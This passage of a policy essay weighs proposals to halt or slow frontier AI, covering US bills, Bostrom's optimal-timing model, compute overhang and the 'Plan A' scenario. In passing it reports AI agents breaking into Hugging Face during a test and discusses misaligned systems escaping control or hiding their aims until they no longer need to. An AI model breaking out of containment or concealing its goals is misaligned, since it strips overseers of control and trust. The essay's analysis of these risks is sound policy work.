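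Trump also created a Super Intelligence Force of senior officials in October and gave it 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities. The force told developers to report incidents, as Stan (2026) noted in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, investigated several AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices. Baker Botts links the increased pressure from federal agencies to the recent break-ins, but Axios reported that the FTC investigation began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, so the attack cannot have been the investigation's original cause. Senator Josh Hawley's inquiry into OpenAI was a direct response to the attack.

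State laws are also poor evidence for the crisis argument. California passed its law on frontier AI in September 2025, and New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December, though it takes effect only in January 2027. Legislators passed both without a disaster first, which counts slightly in favour of acting early, but neither law attempts anything close to a halt.

The incidents helped to move a ban on superintelligence from advocacy papers into a bill in Congress. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed to permanently ban superintelligence and pause work on advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, but it was unlikely to pass. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for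 AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the pause would cover systems trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, ten times MIRI's limit, and people who recklessly broke some of the rules could face 20 years in prison. The bill was still in committee in December, and a law of this kind would bind only the United States.

The elections on 3 November improved the prospects for milder legislation. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, and that more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. Even if every Democrat voted for a bill, supporters would need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster. Overriding a veto by Trump would take 11 Republican senators and up to 31 more votes in the House. The Democrats have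 not agreed on a plan, and party leaders were still arguing in November about which committees should handle AI.

By early December there were three serious bills on frontier AI, and all three would let the government block dangerous models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) rates the draft SAFE AI Act as the strongest. The act would place government evaluators inside companies and allow a federal agency to limit how fast capabilities grow. Officials could almost immediately issue emergency orders to halt development, but most of the other measures would not take effect for 18 months. If the length of tasks that AI can complete doubled every four months, it would grow about 23-fold in that time.

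The emergency power is perhaps the most important provision for the debate over timing, because it resembles what Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to have ready. If Congress passed it, an alarmed American government could act without first passing a new law. Like any emergency power, it could be abused, and it would not stop a Chinese developer.

A second scandal showed how quickly attention can shift from one danger to another during a crisis. After reports that restricted Nvidia chips might have reached China through one of the company's customers, members of both parties pressed for tighter export controls. Such controls might make a later halt easier to inspect, but they are aimed at China as a threat, and a halt would need China's cooperation.

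The public was still concerned in December. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) cites a September poll in which 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast. It also describes a new campaign, modelled on the 1980s nuclear freeze movement, to halt all frontier AI development. Sanders plans to reintroduce his ban in January, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*.

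Nearly five months after the Hugging Face attack, no binding federal law or international treaty had followed. Governments adopted the Chernobyl conventions in about the same amount of time. The closest international step to a treaty was the incident channel that the United States and China agreed on in September. This suggests that break-ins without visible victims are not enough to produce strict control, at least under a president who opposes it. The events of 2026 provide little evidence about how governments would respond to an AI disaster that killed thousands of people.

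## How long control must last and the risk of lifting it

A temporary halt requires a second transition, from strict global control to a world with ASI. Governments build the regime while they are still racing. When they lift it, they allow what they had all agreed to forbid, and moving first may again bring a large advantage. A temporary halt therefore lowers the total risk only if it makes ASI much safer to build. In the earlier example, where building ASI now carries a 30% risk, ten years of control would lower the total risk only if the risk of building ASI at the end were below 10%.

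### When MIRI would lift the halt

MIRI's draft agreement sets no end date. Its suggested condition for lifting the restrictions is a long record of success in alignment research, which could take decades to build. This caution is consistent with the failure of MIRI's own research programme and with its view that there would be no chance to recover from a first serious mistake with an ASI.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI propose a treaty with no end date in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom notes that they still seem to want superintelligence eventually, and that they suggest a team of genetically engineered geniuses could help the world through the transition. If those people have not been born yet, waiting for them would by itself mean a halt of about thirty years.

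A condition based on evidence is better than a fixed date for lifting the halt, because nobody knows how hard alignment is. But the halt limits the evidence. Researchers could test their methods only on models below the training limit, and a method that works on those might fail on a much more capable system. Governments would eventually have to raise the limit to find out. They would also have to agree on when to do so, and the country with the better AI team would have more reason to call the methods safe than the country that expected to come second.

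### Bostrom's case for a short delay

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) is the most detailed argument against waiting decades. He considers only the interests of people alive now, which he calls a person-affecting perspective, and leaves future generations for later work. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks an aligned superintelligence could prevent most of these deaths by curing disease and reversing ageing. He therefore compares building it to risky surgery for a fatal illness.

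In his simplest model, the average person has 40 years left to live. If superintelligence succeeds, everyone's yearly risk of death falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Building it at once then gives more expected years of life than never building it, unless the chance that it kills everyone is above about 97%, because a 3% chance of living 1,400 years averages out to 42 years.

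The choice becomes more interesting if the danger falls with time. The model needs four inputs: the chance of catastrophe if someone launches superintelligence today, p₀; the rate at which safety work reduces that chance, r; the yearly death rate without superintelligence, m₀; and the death rate after a success, m₁. After t years the danger is p₀e^(−rt). Bostrom's formula for the best delay amounts to launching once the danger has fallen to

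(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

or immediately if it is already lower.

If the danger starts at 50% and falls by 10% of its current value each year, r is about 0.105. With death rates of 1/40 and 1/1,400, the threshold is 19%. The danger takes 9.4 years to fall that far, and about a fifth of the people alive at the start would die during the wait. Waiting still raises the whole group's average life expectancy, from 700 years with an immediate launch to about 910.

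In the next table, the starting danger stays at 50% and the speed of safety progress varies. The delays are Bostrom's, and the last column follows from his formula.

| Yearly cut in the danger | Best delay | Danger at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% or less | None | 50% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1% |
| 99% | 11.9 months | 0.5% |

A long delay is worthwhile only when safety improves at a moderate pace. If progress is very slow, people die waiting while the risk barely falls, and if it is very fast, the safety work is finished soon enough that a long delay is unnecessary.

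The best delay stays within three years of 9.4 under the following changes in assumptions. If people value each later year 3% less than the one before, it rises to 11.3 years. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good, it falls to 6.7 years, and if people are moderately averse to gambling with their lives as well, it rises to 8.4. The old and the sick should generally want an earlier launch than the young and healthy, since fewer of them would survive a long delay.

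### Why he would pause late

Bostrom divides the time before launch into two phases. In the first, nobody can yet build AGI, and safety researchers have to work on weaker systems. In the second, developers have an AGI but hold back from deploying it widely. He expects safety to improve fastest at the start of the second phase, because researchers can then study the real system and use it to help them. He expects progress to slow as the easy problems run out.

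One of his scenarios starts with AGI already available. The danger falls by 70% a year for the first 0.3 years, 25% a year for the next year, 5% a year for the five years after that, and 2% a year from then on. A danger of 50% would fall to 35% in under four months and to 26% after sixteen months, but would still be about 20% after more than six years. The best pause in this scenario lasts for the first sixteen months.

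This is why he advises developers to be "swift to harbor, slow to berth", reaching AGI quickly and then pausing before they deploy it. When he lets people choose the length of the first phase too, the best plan in his model is often to shorten or skip it. If AGI is five years away and the danger is again 50%, the best plan is to build AGI immediately, if that were possible, and launch it sixteen months later.

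The advice depends heavily on the assumed burst of safety progress. It also assumes that the danger begins at launch and that the AGI does no harm while researchers study it. But the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did so during a test. A more capable system might escape, or thieves might steal it, during the months when safety progress is supposed to be fastest. A leading developer would also have to stop just when its product was most valuable and its rivals were a few months behind. Bostrom acknowledges that a highly competitive race leaves less room for the leader to pause.

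He is more convincing about testing. In one version of the model, nobody knows how dangerous the system is at first, and each safety test gives some information. The best plan is then a rule to launch early if the tests go well and wait longer if they do not. In the scenario just described, testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 to 5.1 years and lowers the average danger at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. The gain is small because he assumes the tests are infrequent and crude. MIRI's condition for lifting a halt is also a rule of this kind, though with a far stricter standard.

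### How a pause could do harm

Bostrom doesn't treat his model as support for any particular policy. Even if a well-run pause would help, he warns, the attempt to get one could go wrong in many ways:

- The pause comes too early and people refuse another one later, or warnings go unheeded, nothing terrible happens, and the people who gave them lose credibility.
- Badly designed rules add paperwork and slow useful products without reducing the real danger.
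- Development moves underground, to less careful countries or into exempt military projects.
- The campaign for a pause convinces governments that AI is a strategic prize, or an agreement leads to cheating and to conflict over accusations of cheating.
- The economy shrinks, and people fight harder over what is left.
- Some campaigners turn to violence, or AI companies close ranks and push safety researchers aside.
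- The world stays exposed for longer to existing AI and to other dangers that better AI could have reduced.
- The apparatus that enforces the pause moves the world towards totalitarian rule.
- Chips and algorithms keep improving, and AI advances explosively when the pause ends.
- The pause never ends.

The list doesn't include the likelihood of each failure, and preventing some of them can make others more likely. A strict worldwide halt would do more to prevent secret or military projects, but it would create a stronger enforcement apparatus and be more likely to last too long. Bostrom finds a pause by a leading developer relatively attractive because it ends by itself when a competitor catches up. This also limits the pause to the few months such a lead provides, and MIRI expects alignment to take far longer.

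### Objections to the timing model

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström first objects that Bostrom's paper leaves out future generations. Bostrom's earlier work had helped make their welfare central to the study of existential risk. A critic on the forum where Bostrom posted the paper argued that, by the same reasoning, every past generation should have gambled everything on a slim chance of immortality.

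Bostrom answered that he doesn't endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth. He thinks it may be one part of a more plausible view, and that philosophers should work out what each part implies. This is a fair defence of the paper as philosophy, but restricting the analysis to that view has a large effect on the answer. A 2021 model by Binder, which Bostrom cites, assumes instead that only humanity's long-term survival matters. In that model, it is best to launch once another year of safety work would add no more to the chance of survival than a year of waiting would take away. With the same 50% starting danger and 10% yearly progress, and a 0.5% yearly risk of catastrophe during the halt, the best delay is about 23 years and the danger at launch is under 5%. If the yearly risk were only 0.1%, the best delay would be about 38 years.

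Häggström's second objection is that the model is based on welfare and mostly leaves out what people want. Many people care about their descendants or the survival of humanity, and he doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% chance of being killed by AI in return for living to 1,000. Bostrom replied on the forum that concern for children favours a later launch and concern for parents favours an earlier one, but this reply covers only relatives who are alive today.

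The third objection concerns consent. Häggström thinks developers should have the support of a solid majority of the world's population before building superintelligence, and is shocked that the paper never mentions this. Bostrom had told a forum critic who raised a similar point that a patient can make the final decision about surgery and still want someone to analyse the risks. That is true, but building superintelligence would put billions of people at risk, including those who had refused.

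The medical gains are also an assumption. If superintelligence raised remaining life expectancy from 40 years to only 60, the highest danger at which launching immediately is better than never launching would fall from 97% to 33%. In the example with a 50% starting danger, the best delay would double to about 19 years. Progress in ordinary medicine would also favour waiting. Bostrom says that if people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years, it might make sense to postpone AGI for 50 years. Other readers noted that the model leaves out futures worse than death, such as permanent servitude under rulers whom a superintelligence obeys.

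These objections don't refute Bostrom's strongest point, which is that delay has victims and anyone arguing for a long halt has to count them. The objections mainly affect how long the delay should be. His best delay is about nine years, but it becomes a few decades for someone who gives most weight to future generations, which is close to what MIRI expects.

### What builds up during a halt

Overhang is computing power or ideas that accumulate unused during a halt and allow a sudden jump in AI capability when the halt ends. Suppose a halt lasts five years and limits only the size of training runs. Factories keep making chips, and the computing power available for a single run doubles each year. Researchers keep improving algorithms at the rate Scher and colleagues assume, so each year a given ability needs a third of the computing it needed the year before.

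Without a halt, these two trends would make the largest possible run about six times as effective each year. Developers would use each year's gain as it came and could learn from the results. Under the halt, the gains accumulate unused. When it ends, the first company to fill a data centre can start a run about 7,800 times as effective as the last legal one. Five years of progress then arrive in a few months, and nobody has any experience of the systems in between.

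The result changes if the halt covers research as well as training. The table assumes that a research ban slows algorithmic progress to a tenth of its usual rate, the smaller of the slowdowns Scher guessed MIRI's ban might achieve.

| What the halt stops | How much more effective a run could be after five years | Normal progress stored up |
|---|---|---|
| Large training runs | 7,800 times | 5 years |
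| Training runs and growth in chips | 240 times | 3.1 years |
| Training runs and most research | 55 times | 2.2 years |
| All three | 1.7 times | 4 months |

Overhang is therefore a strong objection to a partial halt but a weaker one to MIRI's proposed full agreement, which restricts research and the design and manufacture of better chips. Even under a full halt, ordinary computers might improve enough for people to build dangerous AI on them, which is Bostrom's extreme case.

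These figures probably exaggerate the jump. Investors would fund fewer chips if nobody could train new models on them, and skilled researchers would take other jobs. Governments could also lift the halt slowly. If they raised the training limit tenfold each year, the limit would take three years to rise from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, and inspectors could stop the process at any point. But this works only if the regime is still strong enough to enforce each new limit. If the agreement collapsed in a crisis, governments that no longer trusted each other would have immediate access to everything it had held back.

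In 2023, Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts, a research group that studies the history of technology for clues about AI, looked for overhangs in other technologies and found no clear example. This makes a dramatic jump less likely when controls on AI are lifted, but the evidence is limited because few technologies have faced a worldwide ban on one stage of development while earlier stages continued.

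American and Soviet weapons designers kept working during the nuclear testing moratorium that began in late 1958. When the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, it carried out dozens of tests in about two months, including the largest explosion people have ever produced. This burst of testing did not upset the nuclear balance, because both countries already had enough weapons to destroy each other. A similar burst of AI development after controls were lifted would be more dangerous if one of the first new systems could give its owner a decisive advantage or escape human control.

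### Whether a halt would become permanent

A halt could also last long after the reasons for it had gone. Bostrom describes how this might happen without anyone deciding on a permanent ban. People tend to fear an immediate danger much more than a distant one, so they might postpone the launch each time its date arrived. The people in charge might also usually be healthy enough to wait, and healthy successors would replace them as they aged. Competition would normally break this pattern, but a single global authority would have no competitors.

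Whaling shows how a temporary halt can persist. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted to stop commercial whaling from 1986 and to review the decision by 1990. Its scientists developed a cautious method for setting safe catches, which the commission accepted in 1994. The commission has still not lifted the ban, because that requires a three-quarters majority and many members now oppose commercial whaling altogether. Japan left in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling. An AI halt could persist in the same way if alignment researchers declared success but the public had come to see superintelligence as wrong in itself. Some countries might then leave the agreement, and they would probably not be the most careful ones.

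Restrictions on genetic engineering, by contrast, were loosened in stages. In 1974 leading biologists called for a pause on some experiments that combined DNA from different species. At the Asilomar conference in California in February 1975, they agreed to replace the pause with safety rules, which governments relaxed as experience accumulated. The scientists who had paused their work wanted to resume it, and each new experiment put only a few people at risk. It is not clear that either condition would hold for ASI.

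People would disagree about how bad a permanent halt would be. On Bostrom's person-affecting view, the loss is that nearly everyone now alive would die of causes that superintelligence might have prevented. Many people who never expected to live for centuries would accept that in exchange for safety. The yearly risk of catastrophe under control is a stronger objection, since at the hypothetical 0.5% a year used earlier, it would reach 39% over a century. However, a later generation could still lift a halt that had gone on too long, provided the enforcers could be removed, whereas nobody could undo a misaligned ASI.

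### When faster growth lowers the total risk

Leopold Aschenbrenner made the economic case against stopping in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2020), which he later revised with the economist Philip Trammell. As Bostrom summarises the original, humanity is in a "time of perils", advanced enough to build technologies that could destroy it but not yet rich enough to spend heavily on protection. Faster growth may raise the near-term danger but reduce the chance that a catastrophe ever happens.

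Faster growth can reduce the total danger in two ways. It shortens the time spent at each dangerous level of technology. It also makes people richer, so another car or holiday matters less to them and they will give up more consumption for safety. In the favourable case, the yearly danger rises for a while and then falls, and faster growth makes it fall sooner.

The first reason applies to state risk but not to step risk. As an invented example, suppose humanity has to get through 30 dangerous years, each with a 1% risk of catastrophe, and three risky steps, such as building the first ASI.

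| Speed | Years in danger | Risk at each step | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 30 | 5% | 37% |
| Twice as fast, steps no riskier | 15 | 5% | 26% |
| Twice as fast, steps twice as risky | 15 | 10% | 37% |

Speed helps a great deal if each step stays as safe as before, but the benefit disappears if speed doubles the risk of each step. With ASI, people mostly fear one step, and alignment researchers want more time to prepare for it. The second reason also assumes that societies will spend their new wealth on safety, but competing companies and states may not.

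Under the model, stopping at a dangerous level of technology is still a bad idea if the halt leaves the yearly danger unchanged. If the world froze AI just after it could help terrorists design a virus, but before it could help doctors respond, the world would face that risk every year. Designers of a halt need to explain how it would lower the yearly danger while AI stays at that level.

### Plan A: a slowdown in place of a halt

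The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, tries to avoid both a race and a freeze. Its "Plan A" is a recommendation in the form of a scenario, in which the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040 while AI keeps improving. Without the deal, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030. A Japanese report, ITmedia's *「AIがもたらす破滅の回避には米中合意が必要」 レポートが描く人類とAIの生存戦略*, gives the main dates:

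| Period | What happens under Plan A |
|---|---|
| 2029 | The United States and China agree to pause the development of new models, while people go on using existing ones |
| By 2030 | Most countries join a consortium that manages development |
| 2030 to 2035 | AI advances no further than the level of top human experts and spreads through the economy |
| 2035 to 2039 | The limit stays in place while researchers complete the work on alignment |
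| From 2040 | Governments relax the limit if the new methods have proved safe, and developers move on to ASI |

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the project, explained the plan in a podcast interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarised. The plan has four principles: buying time, making AI research completely transparent, spreading AI widely, and keeping the progress reversible. Even with this slowdown, the economy would roughly double every year at peak growth, and only 8% of Americans would have jobs by 2036 or 2037. According to ITmedia, the government would by then be paying each American about a million dollars a year from the income that AI and robots produce.

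Under the plan, American and Chinese companies would publish how they train models and what happens in their research clusters, but customers' conversations would remain private. Each country would regulate its own companies and let the others check. The United States would allow its rivals to catch up, and both countries would limit how fast their computing power grew. Kokotajlo thinks Washington should begin with its own laws and then invite China to match them, since Chinese developers rely heavily on American progress and would slow down too. He expects hundreds of officials on each side to work together continuously, much as the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated in the Second World War while also spying on each other.

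He considers the checking feasible. About 99% of the computing power that matters for AI is in large data centres that governments could declare, and the initial equipment would cost less than $10 billion. The AI Futures Project estimates that a covert effort in the scenario would have less than a 10% chance of staying hidden and winning. A reader of the project's blog objected that China could gain by signing and cheating even if its covert effort failed, because the deal would slow America. Transparency reduces this advantage, since both countries would see the same research, but the country that is ahead would still give up more.

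| | MIRI's halt | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| AI during the period of control | Stays close to its level at the start | Rises to the level of top human experts |
| Research on general AI | Mostly forbidden | Allowed and published |
| Computing power | Inspectors track chips, and nobody designs better ones | Keeps growing under a limit |
| Length | Open, perhaps decades | Until about 2040, or longer if alignment remains unsolved |

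The biggest weakness is overhang. Kokotajlo says that if the deal broke down, countries would race again with ten or even a hundred times as much computing power as before. His remedy, which the project calls "mutually assured compute destruction", is to destroy the data centres built since the deal. But by 2035 AI and robots would be doing about 85% of the work, so destroying those data centres would ruin the economy. That should deter governments from breaking the deal, but it would also make the threat hard to carry out. Destroying the data centres also wouldn't return the world to 2029, because everyone would still have the published research, and copies of expert-level models would fit on the machines that remained.

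Those models create a second problem. AI that matches the best human experts can do AI research, so only the rules would prevent people from using it to build superintelligence. It could also replace soldiers and officials, removing the best protection against a coup, which an early halt would have kept. Plan A relies on many companies and countries having equally good AI, so that no single leader controls it.

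Timing is a third difficulty. The deal in the scenario comes in 2029, but Kokotajlo's median estimate is that AI will have taken over all AI research by the end of 2028. He and his colleagues want governments to start much sooner than they do in the scenario. They put the chance that anything like Plan A happens at 5% to 20%, and Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* compared the scenario's display of international cooperation to a fairy tale. MIRI's halt needs at least as much cooperation, so doubts about cooperation are no reason to prefer it. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the scenario, points out in *Plan A* (2026) that nobody has publicly worked through the rival plans in nearly as much detail, and that they may contain difficulties nobody has noticed.

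Even if governments adopted the plan, Kokotajlo would expect roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe. Someone who shares Ord's 10% estimate for unaligned AI this century would consider that too dangerous. Kokotajlo accepts the risk because he thinks AI systems would more likely than not turn on their makers under present conditions.

The choice between the two plans depends mainly on whether expert-level AI could help solve alignment. Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers could solve it alone in a decade, but thinks a billion honest AI researchers working at a hundred times human speed might need only a few years. If he is right, a full halt would forgo that help and prolong the danger by decades. But he also warns that a misaligned system could hide its aims until it no longer needed to. Plan A allows the pause to continue indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved, but by then expert-level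 AI systems would already be running most of the economy.
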